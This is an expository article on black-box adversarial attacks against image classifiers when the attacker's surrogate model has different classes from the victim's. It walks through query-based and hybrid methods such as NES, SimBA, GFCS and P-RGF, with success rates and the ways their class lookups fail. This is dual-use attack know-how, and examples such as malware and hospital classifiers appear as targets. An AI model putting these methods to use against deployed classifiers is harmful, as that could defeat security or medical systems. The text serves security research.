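# Black-box adversarial attacks when the surrogate and victim models have different classes

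## Black-box attacks, class scores and surrogate models

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the parameters of the model under attack, called the victim model, and can at most send it images and see its outputs. Many black-box attacks therefore use a surrogate model, to which the attacker has full access, to estimate how the victim model will respond to a change in the image.

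Researchers have mostly tested such attacks on image classifiers, using a surrogate and a victim with the same classes, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In practice, attackers may not have a surrogate whose classes match the victim's, because the owner of a medical or industrial classifier chooses classes to suit the task. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found little work on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, a case it described as perhaps the most relevant in practice. Whether a surrogate still helps in that case depends on which part of it the attack uses.

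### Classifiers, scores and perturbations

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, 150,528 in all, which programs commonly scale to lie between 0 and 1. From these the classifier computes one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The raw scores, or logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

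pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

The source class is the class the victim first assigns to the image, "cat" in this example. An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim outputs any other class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the victim outputs one particular class that the attacker chose in advance, the target class. For both goals attackers commonly track the margin loss, which is the score of a competing class minus the score of the source class:

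L(x) = zₜ(x) − zₛ(x)

In a targeted attack, t is the target class. In an untargeted attack, t is the class that currently scores highest apart from the source class. The cat picture starts at 3 − 5 = −2, and the attacker tries to increase this number. Once it is above zero, the source class no longer has the highest score, but a targeted attack must continue until the target outscores every other class as well. Some authors, including Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) in *Square Attack*, subtract in the opposite order and try to decrease the number.

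An attacker who sees probabilities but not logits can still compute this margin, because the softmax denominator cancels and log pₜ − log pₛ equals zₜ − zₛ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, found the logarithm essential to their attack because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which dominates the others on the plain probability scale.

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Without a limit on its size, the attacker could succeed by substituting a photograph of something else. Size is usually measured by the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes, or the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, set an l-infinity limit of 16/255, so no colour value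 may change by more than 16 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, set an l2 limit of √(0.001·D), where D is the number of input values. For 150,528 values, the limit is about 12.3. An attacker can reach this limit by changing every value by about 8 steps in 255, or by switching about 150 values from one extreme to the other.

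### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. A small step along the gradient raises the loss more than a step of the same l2 length in any other direction. Black-box attackers cannot access the victim's gradient. Score-based attacks use the victim's class scores, while decision-based, or label-only, attacks use only its top label. Some commercial services return scores for only a few top classes, and Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for that setting. In the most restrictive case, the attacker cannot query the victim before submitting the final image.

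Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much class scores help an attacker. They ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, and limited the perturbation to an l-infinity norm of 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Successful attacks | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
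| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. A label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes, so most small changes to the image give the attacker no information, whereas almost every change shifts a score slightly. Part of the gap came from the algorithms of the time. When Suya and colleagues adapted a newer attack to use the top label and its score, a label-only method still mostly outperformed it. Even so, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient and more successful than label-only attacks.

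The attack success rate (ASR) and the query budget summarise a test of this kind. The ASR is the share of test images for which the attack succeeds within its limits. The query budget is the largest number of images the attacker may send to the victim for each test image, often 10,000. Both are hard to interpret without the perturbation limit, because an attack that may change the image more usually needs fewer queries. The choice of test images also affects the ASR. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) used only images that the victim had classified correctly, because an image it already got wrong would count as a success without any change.

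### Transfer

The earliest black-box attacks relied on transfer. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting image to the victim. In a common version, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss, moves every input value a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result to the perturbation limit, and repeats. Transfer can work because networks that learn similar tasks tend to respond to similar features of an image.

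Its success varies between networks. Wang and colleagues applied ten such steps to a ResNet-50 surrogate and then tested the images on other networks. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and ViT, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. A more elaborate method, GRA, raised the rates for VGG-16 and ViT to 84.6% and 46.3%. All these networks have ImageNet's classes, so missing classes don't explain the lower rates. Cheng and colleagues attribute the weakness to the procedure having no way to detect and correct the error when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the victim still answers correctly.

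### Searching with queries alone

A surrogate-free attack uses only the victim's answers. The most direct method measures the gradient one input value at a time. The attacker queries the victim with value i raised by a small amount h, queries it again with the value lowered by h, and divides the difference in loss by 2h. Inception-v3 accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made the method workable in 2017 by updating small batches of values at a time. They also searched first over coarse perturbations, as small as 32 by 32 pixels, and scaled them up to the full image.

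Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that probes random directions across the whole image. One step runs as follows:

1. Draw 25 random directions u, each a list of Gaussian noise as long as the image.
2. For each u, query the victim at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is small (0.001 in their tests). This makes 50 queries.
3. Multiply each u by the difference between its two scores, add up the results, and rescale. The sum is the gradient estimate.
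4. Move every input value a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign, and clip the image to the l-infinity limit.

The third item works because, for small σ, the difference between the two scores is close to 2σ times the inner product of u and the true gradient. The sum weights each direction by this difference, which reverses directions that point downhill, so the average over many draws approaches the gradient. At 50 queries a step, the median of 11,550 queries corresponds to about 230 steps.

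Each estimate is still very poor. A theorem of Cheng and colleagues implies that q uniformly random directions in D dimensions capture, on average, a fraction q/(D + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. For an image of 150,528 values, 50 directions capture about 0.03%, and capturing half would take 150,527. The attack still works because the rest of the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and changes the loss little, while the small useful part accumulates over many steps.

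SimBA, the "simple black-box attack" of Guo and colleagues, does not estimate the gradient. The attacker prepares a set of perpendicular directions of length one and picks one at random. In the simplest set, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. The first query tests the image plus a fixed step along the chosen direction, 0.2 in the ImageNet experiments. If the probability of the source class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, a second query tests the image minus the same step. If neither helps, the attacker discards the direction and draws another. An attacker who uses the margin loss instead of the probability keeps whichever step raises the loss. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, T accepted steps of length ε give a perturbation with an l2 norm of √T·ε, so 400 steps of 0.2 give a norm of 4.

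In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries. Guo and colleagues reported 85.4% and 28,174 queries for NES under its default settings. Cheng and colleagues, using their own settings and a different perturbation limit, reported 98.4% and 969 queries for NES on the same type of network. Because the NES results differ so much between the two setups, the ranking of SimBA and NES is less reliable than it seems.

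A comparison within the SimBA paper is more informative because only the directions change. Adding or subtracting a step along a single pixel value lowers the source class's probability for 73% of directions, compared with 98% for smooth, low-frequency wave patterns. Using these patterns reduced the average to 1,283 queries but also lowered the success rate to 97.8%. The smaller set of directions speeds up most attacks but contains no solution for a few images.

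Andriushchenko and colleagues extended random search with Square Attack. At each step, the attacker changes one randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. The l-infinity version pushes values to the edge of the permitted range from the start, whereas SimBA adds small steps that it can never undo. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the l-infinity version needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier l-infinity attack.

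These methods are several years old but are still used as components of newer attacks. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed six of them, including NES, SimBA and Square Attack, inside a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages. The victim's scores guide each stage. Across eleven victims, the attack reduced average accuracy to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack tested. The new attack used 720 victim queries per image and the transfer attack used none, so the result is stronger evidence that feedback helps than that the new algorithm is better.

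### Directions from a surrogate, answers from the victim

Transfer attacks get a good direction from the surrogate but have no way to correct it. Query search can make corrections using the victim's scores, but most of the directions it tries are poor. Hybrid attacks therefore take the direction from the surrogate and use the victim's scores to decide whether to follow it.

Cheng and colleagues built the surrogate into gradient estimation. In place of uniformly random directions, their attacker samples

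u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·r

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the surrogate. The best λ depends on the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The attacker can estimate it with a few queries. With 50 queries per estimate and 150,528 input values, their formula sets λ to 1 once the similarity reaches about 0.026. In other words, a surrogate gradient almost perpendicular to the true one is already worth more than 50 random probes.

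With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the average number of queries fell from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50, a closely related model, and from 1,309 to 745 on the less similar Inception-v3. The surrogate's gradient helped most at the beginning of an attack and less as the image moved away from its starting point.

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, combined a surrogate with SimBA's rule in an attack called GFCS. The attacker reads the source class and the competing class from the victim's scores, computes the surrogate's gradient of the margin loss between those two classes, and scales it to length one. The attacker tries a fixed step forwards along this gradient, then backwards, pulling the image back inside the l2 limit if necessary, and keeps the first step that raises the victim's margin loss. If neither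 step helps with any available surrogate, the attacker uses random combinations of the surrogate's class-score gradients instead. Against VGG-16, with one surrogate trained on the same classes, the attack took a median of six queries.

The victim's scores determine which two classes enter the surrogate's margin loss. The attacker can compute that loss only if the surrogate has an output for both classes.

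## What it means for two models to have different classes

How often the surrogate lacks one of those two classes depends on how its class space, Y_S, relates to the victim's, Y_V. The class spaces are identical if Y_S = Y_V, as with any two standard ImageNet networks. They overlap partly if they share some classes and at least one model has a class that the other lacks. For example, ImageNet-100 covers 100 of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) lists 19 classes that occur in both, including pineapple, goose and Chihuahua. Class spaces are disjoint if they share no classes, and the same paper gives the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as an example.

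In nested class spaces, one model divides the same things more finely than the other. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes that form 20 broader superclasses, as *From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024) notes. Oak and maple, for example, both belong to the superclass "trees". It matters which model is the finer one. If the surrogate has the 100 classes and the victim has the 20, the attacker can add up the surrogate's probabilities for the five kinds of tree and use the sum as the probability of "trees". In logits, the score of a superclass G is

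z_G = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where the sum runs over the classes in G. If the surrogate has only the 20 superclasses, oak and maple share one output. An attacker who wants the victim to mistake an oak for a maple would subtract this output from itself, so the surrogate's margin loss is always zero and its gradient gives no direction.

A class space is unknown if the attacker does not have its list of classes. The surrogate's and victim's class spaces are still identical, partly overlapping, nested or disjoint, whether or not the attacker knows which.

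Papers define these cases differently. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* reports no overlap in meaning between ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, although ImageNet-100 includes tabby and several breeds of dog, and CIFAR-10 includes cat and dog. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) counts a class as shared if its name matches an ImageNet class exactly or nearly, or if it is a superclass of ImageNet classes. Cat and dog are shared under that rule, so two class spaces that a paper calls disjoint may still be partly nested. The broader rule is more useful to an attacker, because a surrogate with outputs for dog breeds can supply a score for "dog".

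### Numbers, names and meanings

Programs usually refer to a class by the number of its output, and the same number can stand for unrelated classes in different models. Output 9 is breakfast burrito in the label list of Hugging Face's Food-101 and truck in CIFAR-10. An attacker who copies the number 9 from a food classifier into the loss function of a CIFAR-10 surrogate gets a gradient for trucks, with no error message, because the surrogate also has an output 9.

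Names are better evidence than numbers, but they can also mislead. *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) gave GPT-4 the name of each ImageNet class and asked whether people commonly consider it a food. The resulting list of 83 foods includes "wing" and "drumstick", but ImageNet's photographs for these classes show aircraft wings and sticks for playing drums. A program that matched classes by name might therefore pair "wing" with a food classifier's "chicken wings".

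Even a class with the same meaning can look different in two datasets, for example if one contains drawings of geese and the other contains photographs. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* therefore adds a test based on images. It assigns each ImageNet class to a class of the other dataset, runs an unmodified ImageNet network on that dataset's images, and measures how often the class assigned to the network's prediction is correct. An attacker with some labelled photographs of the victim's classes could run the same test on a surrogate.

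How much two class lists overlap depends on the rule for matching classes. Food101, a collection of 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes, shares four class names with ImageNet: pizza, guacamole, hot dog and ice cream. By this strict count, the two overlap partly, in about 4% of Food101's classes. Three more pairs are close. ImageNet has cheeseburger, carbonara and burrito, while Food101 has hamburger, spaghetti carbonara and breakfast burrito. The other 94 dishes, such as paella and pho, have no equally close counterpart, though a few share an ingredient with an ImageNet class, as escargots do with snail. *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) counts 20 ImageNet classes that roughly overlap with Food101, but its list includes bagel and pretzel, which are not Food101 classes, and it notes that an exact mapping is difficult.

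### A missing source class and a missing target class

The margin loss zₜ − zₛ has two terms, and the surrogate may lack either of them. Suppose the victim outputs Food101's classes, the surrogate outputs ImageNet's, and the attacker wants to turn one dish into another. If only exact names count as shared, the 10,100 possible pairs of source and target divide like this:

| Example (source → target) | Classes the surrogate has | Number of pairs | Use of the surrogate's class scores |
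|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog → pizza | Both | 12 | Raise the full margin |
| Pizza → paella | Source only | 388 | Lower the pizza score |
| Paella → pizza | Target only | 388 | Raise the pizza score |
| Paella → pho | Neither | 9,312 | No direct use |

For a targeted attack, a missing target class is a more serious problem than a missing source class. Suppose the surrogate has a class for pizza but none for paella. If the attacker wants the victim to classify a pizza image as paella, the surrogate can help lower the pizza score, but it has no paella score to guide changes towards paella. If the attacker instead wants a paella image classified as pizza, the surrogate can still be used to push the image towards pizza. If the victim's pizza score rises far enough, it will exceed the paella score.

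An untargeted attack is more flexible because any wrong label counts as a success. If the surrogate has the source class, lowering that class's score may be enough. If it doesn't, the attacker can push the image towards any class the two models share. In *DifAttack++*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested GFCS, the hybrid attack of Lord and colleagues, on a commercial image-tagging service. GFCS produced adversarial images in untargeted attacks but not in targeted ones. They attribute the targeted failures to target classes that had no output in the surrogates.

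### Other differences between surrogate and victim

Class mismatch often comes with other differences that can also weaken an attack. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) treated overlap in classes and overlap in training images as separate quantities, and gave both models the same architecture so that architecture would not affect the comparison. They measured success only on images from classes that both models had, so the source class was never missing from either model.

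Two models can have the same classes even if they share no training images. They can also have different classes after training on exactly the same images, as when one network learns CIFAR-100's 100 classes and another learns its 20 superclasses. Even when the classes match, attacks can transfer poorly between networks with different architectures, as in tests by Wang and colleagues.

A victim can also closely resemble the surrogate but have different classes. *FoodAI* (2019) describes a food-recognition service whose developers took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further to recognise 756 kinds of food and drink. An attacker's public ImageNet network might have the same architecture as the victim, and weights similar to those the victim started from, but it would lack outputs for most of those foods.

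The term "open-set" adds to the confusion because in image recognition it describes a task where the classifier must reject images that belong to none of its classes. In an attack with mismatched classes, the victim usually has a class for the image but the surrogate doesn't, and the surrogate doesn't need to reject the image. A standard surrogate couldn't reject it anyway, because softmax always distributes a total probability of one over the classes the model has. Given a photograph of pho, for example, an ImageNet network still produces 1,000 probabilities, none of them for pho.

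### Three meanings of an open-set attack

Attack research has no single definition of "open-set" either. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the term in tests of CG-Attack, which learns from surrogates what effective perturbations look like and adjusts them with queries to the victim. Liu and colleagues used it for DifAttack++, which searches for perturbations among image features learned with the help of surrogates. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used it for the Dispersed Sampling Attack, a label-only method that creates many varied perturbations on surrogates and tries them on the victim.

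| Attack | Stated condition for "open-set" | Classes of surrogate and victim in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | The attacker does not know the victim's training set | Case 1: identical. Case 2: disjoint |
| DifAttack++ | The victim's training set is unknown | ImageNet against Food101, and against ObjectNet without the classes it shares with ImageNet |
| Dispersed Sampling Attack | The attacker's dataset is entirely different from the victim's training set | Identical |

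All three conditions concern training data, and none requires the classes to differ. In Case 1, Feng and colleagues split the training images of every class in half and trained the surrogates on one half and the victim on the other. In Case 2, which they describe as an extreme setting, they split the classes instead, so on CIFAR-10 the surrogates had five classes and the victim had the other five. Only Case 2 tests what happens when the victim's classes are missing from the surrogates.

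Shen and colleagues used the same split as Case 1. They define the dataset as "entirely different", and elsewhere allow a partially different one, but in their experiment each side received a random half of the images for every label. The result is therefore evidence about new training images and not about missing classes, even though the paper reports it under the heading other authors use for disjoint classes.

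Liu and colleagues define closed-set and open-set attacks by different criteria. In a closed-set attack, the surrogate and victim have the same image categories, while in an open-set attack, the victim's training set is unknown. A victim with familiar classes and unknown training images fits both definitions. In their experiments, they removed the classes that overlap with ImageNet from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied positions and surroundings. They describe no such step for Food101, so pizza and the other three shared dishes presumably stayed in. If the test images were spread evenly over the 101 dishes, only about one in 25 would have had a source class with an exact match in the surrogate. That overlap is too small to explain a high success rate, but the classes are not strictly disjoint.

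### A tagging service with unknown labels

Commercial services are harder to classify. Imagga, an image-tagging company, offers a model that recognises over 3,000 types of everyday object and returns a list of labels with confidence scores. Feng and colleagues attacked it using 20 ImageNet photographs and surrogates trained on ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three labels from the list, so each image had three source classes instead of one.

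They assigned this test to Case 2 on the grounds that the surrogates and the victim have disjoint training sets, but Case 2 also requires disjoint classes. No one can confirm that the training sets are disjoint either, because one of them is unknown. A list of over 3,000 everyday objects very probably includes some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The test photographs make a match even more likely, because each one shows something for which the surrogates have an output. The victim's class space is unknown, but it most plausibly overlaps in part with the surrogates'. A stricter test would use photographs of objects that ImageNet lacks.

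The attacker also learns about the victim's classes during such an attack, because each reply includes label names that the attacker can compare with the surrogate's list. The three top labels may all have close counterparts in ImageNet for one photograph and none for another, so the mismatch between classes can vary by image even when the service is the same.

Some services have two class spaces. Shen and colleagues attacked image-recognition services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent that return both major and minor categories. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the major category, which is harder than changing the minor one. Confusing two breeds of dog, for example, would change only the minor category. Whether the surrogate's classes are finer or coarser than the victim's therefore depends partly on which category the attacker wants to change.

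### Why attackers may not know the victim's classes

An attacker who has the victim's class list can sometimes remove the mismatch by collecting photographs of each class and training a new surrogate on them. Feng and colleagues had this attacker in mind for Case 1. Richards and colleagues doubt that attackers usually have such a list. They ask when an attacker would realistically know nothing about the victim's model yet have exactly the same class labels, and even the same training data. The earlier transfer studies they reviewed either assumed that the attacker knows the classes or did not discuss it.

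One example is malware classification. Antivirus products sort malicious programs into families, but each product has its own families and definitions, and these change as new malware appears. Malware writers have an obvious reason to attack these classifiers. Another example is a hospital model that estimates the type and level of a patient's pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might want to mislead the model and could collect photographs of faces. But medicine has many competing scales and definitions of pain, and an outsider would probably not know which one the hospital used for its labels.

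Commercial secrecy is a more ordinary reason. Richards and colleagues found that the documentation of Clarifai, another image-recognition company, gave only a minimum number of classes for many of its models and no complete list. Companies also test hidden features before release, and these can include new classes. Some production systems have millions of classes, and a few have up to 100 million, so an attacker could hardly reproduce them all even with a complete list.

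A list of the victim's classes can also go out of date. FoodAI's developers built their system so that they could add, remove or merge classes. If they merged two kinds of noodle soup, a surrogate that had matched the old list would then have finer classes than the victim.

These examples are a good reason not to assume that two models have identical classes, but they do not suggest that models typically have no classes in common. Two pain scales describe the same range of experience, and two antivirus products must deal with many of the same programs. Richards and colleagues expect the classes to overlap to an unknown degree, because an attacker can predict the general purpose of such a system without being able to predict its labels. Their attacker also sees none of the victim's outputs. An attacker who can query the victim and read its labels has less to guess, but an ImageNet surrogate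 still has no output for "paella", even if the attacker knows that this is the victim's top label.

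## Why attacks through the surrogate's class scores fail

An attacker who receives the label "paella" from the victim still has to use it to decide how to change the image. In GFCS, the attacker looks up the victim's classes among the surrogate's outputs and follows the gradient of the scores found there. P-RGF, in which Cheng and colleagues mix a surrogate's gradient into random sampling, contains a similar lookup, as do Subspace Attack and BASES. All four attacks were tested mainly on surrogates and victims with the same classes, where the lookup cannot go wrong. When the classes differ, it can fail in three ways, only one of which produces an error message.

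### The class lookup in GFCS

GFCS stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". Before each step of an untargeted attack, the attacker finds the victim's two highest-scoring classes and takes the outputs at the same indices from a randomly chosen surrogate. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin loss between these two outputs and tests a step along it on the victim, then a step in the opposite direction. If neither step helps, the attacker tries the next surrogate, and uses random combinations of class-score gradients only after trying every surrogate.

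This lookup takes the class numbers from the victim's ranking and the scores from the surrogate. Lord and colleagues describe the numbers as "defined by the ranking according to v", the victim, but evaluated on whichever network the loss belongs to. Their only "hard" requirement for a surrogate is that it be a differentiable function from images to the output space Y. The victim has the same output space, so both models must have the same number of class scores. Each class number must also stand for the same class in both models. The definition does not state this condition, but two standard ImageNet networks satisfy it automatically.

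Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found similar unstated assumptions in transfer attacks. They report that existing methods rely on the victim's training dataset and number of classes, although a black-box attacker should have neither. They conclude that the literature does not show how strong such attacks really are.

The runner-up can also change as the attack changes the image. Suppose the victim outputs Food101's classes, the surrogate outputs ImageNet's, and the attacker starts from a photograph of a hot dog. The surrogate has classes for both hot dog and pizza, so the attacker can compute the margin loss while pizza is the runner-up. If lobster roll overtakes pizza a few steps later, the attacker can no longer compute the loss, because the surrogate has no lobster roll class.

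For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues replace the margin loss with the logarithm of the target class's probability. For a surrogate with logits z, the loss and its gradient are

log pₜ = zₜ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

∇ log pₜ = ∇zₜ − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

where t is the target class and the sums run over all the surrogate's classes. The source class has no term of its own, so a surrogate without it can still supply this gradient. A surrogate without the target class cannot, because ∇zₜ does not exist. The remaining sum would only push the image away from the classes that the surrogate currently finds most probable, and that direction is the same for every target.

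### Results with matching classes

Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet images per victim, with up to 10,000 queries per image. They also tested a version without the random combinations, in which an attack ends as soon as no surrogate's loss gradient helps. The first three columns of results are for a single surrogate, ResNet-152.

| Victim | Median queries, full GFCS | Success, full GFCS | Success, loss gradients only | Success, loss gradients only, four surrogates |
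|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 80.20% |

With loss gradients alone, the attack on VGG-16 got stuck on 829 of the 2,000 images, even though every class number was correct. Most of GFCS's successful attacks took about ten queries or fewer and needed little besides the loss gradient. The low query counts therefore depend mainly on the class lookup, while the near-perfect success rates depend on the random combinations used when the lookup fails.

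Targeted attacks relied on the random combinations more often. With four surrogates and a randomly chosen ImageNet class as the target, the attacks needed them at least once for more than half of 1,000 images. The surrogates had an output for every target class, so having the right output does not guarantee a useful gradient.

### Three ways the lookup can fail

Food101's classes are numbered 0 to 100, but a CIFAR-10 surrogate only has outputs 0 to 9. If the victim's ranking contains class 71, the program stops with an error because the surrogate has no output with that number. Only 90 of the 10,100 possible pairs of source and competing class avoid this error. Matching classes by name doesn't help, since CIFAR-10 has no classes for dishes.

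**Misnumbered class.** The remaining 90 pairs run without an error but give the wrong scores. For example, the class number for breakfast burrito returns the surrogate's score for "truck". This mistake is harder to notice with an ImageNet surrogate, because all 10,100 pairs run when the surrogate has 1,000 outputs. ImageNet's standard class list begins with several hundred animals, so the attacker would compute a margin between two animals for every pair of dishes. Matching classes by name corrects the numbers of the four dishes that appear in both lists, but the other 97 then have no matching output.

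A margin computed with the wrong class numbers can still be useful by accident. Lord and colleagues point out that the margin gradient is a weighted sum of all the class-score gradients, with weight 1 for the competing class, −1 for the source class and 0 for the rest. A numbering error moves the two nonzero weights to other classes. The resulting direction still changes the surrogate's scores and may also change the victim's.

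**Uninformative gradient.** When the surrogate lacks a class, the attacker may substitute one of its existing outputs, but that output's gradient may be almost perpendicular to the victim's. A step in either direction along it then hardly changes the victim's margin loss, even if the code runs and the classes are numbered as intended. The 38.25% success rate on Inception-v3 suggests that this can also happen when the classes match.

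An attacker can find a misnumbered class by comparing the two models' lists of class names, if both are available. An uninformative gradient can be detected only by querying the victim. GFCS does this at every step, using the victim's own scores and class numbers, so it never accepts a step that lowers the victim's margin loss. But it returns to the surrogates' loss gradients after each accepted step, so m surrogates with useless gradients waste 2m queries per accepted step, or eight queries with four surrogates.

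### An example with linear models

A model with three input values is enough to show how the plus-or-minus test helps and where it stops helping. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the changes to these values, and let the victim's margin loss be

L(x) = −1 + 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

Its gradient is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length one. The attack succeeds once L is above zero. The surrogate has two classes, A and B, whose scores have the gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An attacker who copies the victim's class numbers gets the margin "B minus A":

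(0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 1)

This vector has length √2. Its cosine similarity with the victim's gradient is −0.8/√2, or about −0.57. The table gives the victim's margin loss after one step of length 1 in each direction.

| Search direction | Cosine with the victim's gradient | Loss after a step forwards | Loss after a step backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A (misnumbered) | −0.57 | −1.57 | −0.43 |
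| B alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A alone | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Victim's own gradient | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker follows "B minus A" forwards without checking the victim's scores. After three steps the loss has fallen to about −2.70, so the altered image is further from success than the original. With GFCS's test, the attacker tries the forward step, sees the loss fall and takes the backward step instead. Two of these backward steps raise the loss to 0.13 and use four queries in total.

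Reversing the sign does not make the direction more efficient. In a linear model, the perturbation length needed to raise the loss by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cosine between the perturbation and the victim's gradient. A perturbation along the victim's gradient reaches the boundary at a length of 1, one along class A's gradient at 1.25, and one along the reversed margin at 1.77. Under an l2 limit of 1.5, an attack along the reversed margin would therefore fail even though the loss would rise at every step.

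Class B alone does not help the attacker, because the victim does not use the third value. The surrogate's gradient for class A is a useful direction, but the attacker will not find it with a lookup that returns B.

Real networks are not linear, so a gradient predicts the loss only for small changes. When the cosine is close to zero, the curvature of the loss can outweigh its slope, and the victim's margin loss can fall in both directions. The attacker then has to find another direction.

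### The lookup in P-RGF, Subspace Attack and BASES

The other three attacks need fewer classes from the victim's ranking than GFCS does, because they take any competing class from the surrogate's outputs. They differ more in how much the victim's scores can correct a bad gradient.

| Attack | Class needed, untargeted | Class needed, targeted | What the victim's scores can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
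| GFCS | Source and runner-up | Target | The sign of each step, and whether to take it |
| P-RGF | Source | Target | The sign of the surrogate's gradient and its weight |
| Subspace Attack | Source | Target | The sign and size of each gradient's contribution |
| BASES | Source | Target | Only the weights of the surrogates |

Each step of P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) uses the class once, when the attacker computes the gradient v of the surrogate's loss for a label y, for example −log p_y. In an untargeted attack, y is the source class, so the attacker cannot compute v if the surrogate has no output for that class.

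The rest of the step needs no class from the surrogate. The attacker finds the slope of the victim's loss along v by comparing the loss at x with the loss a tiny distance away in that direction. Every ten iterations, the attacker also uses ten random probes to estimate the length of the victim's gradient. Dividing the slope by this length gives the cosine similarity between v and the gradient. If the similarity is negative, the attacker reverses v, which makes it positive. With 150,528 input values and 50 queries per estimate, if the similarity is then below about 0.0026, the formula of Cheng and colleagues gives the surrogate a weight of zero, and the attacker samples random directions as if there were no surrogate.

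P-RGF should therefore lose its advantage when v is misnumbered or uninformative, but not fail altogether. When the classes matched, Cheng and colleagues needed an average of 331 queries on VGG-16 with the surrogate and 749 without it. Much of the gain came from adjusting the weight, since a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the average only to 710. They did not test a surrogate with other classes, so the prediction that P-RGF would then need about 749 queries comes only from the formula.

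The paper tests only untargeted attacks and calls the extension to targeted ones straightforward. The formula is easy to adapt, but the targeted version requires the surrogate to have the target class.

*Subspace Attack* estimates the victim's gradient entirely from surrogate gradients. In the version Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) describe, the attacker picks one surrogate at random and computes the gradient u of its loss for the label y. The attacker then sends the victim two images, one perturbed along the current gradient estimate plus a little of u, and the other along the estimate minus a little of u. The difference between the victim's two losses determines how much of u to add to the estimate, and with which sign. As in GFCS, a reversed gradient therefore does no lasting harm, but if the surrogate has no output for y, the attacker cannot compute u and has nothing to add to the estimate.

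A few surrogates may not provide enough different gradient directions, so Yan and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random parts of each surrogate. With surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, this reduced the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%. Dropout cannot make up for a missing class, because every gradient is still computed from the output for y.

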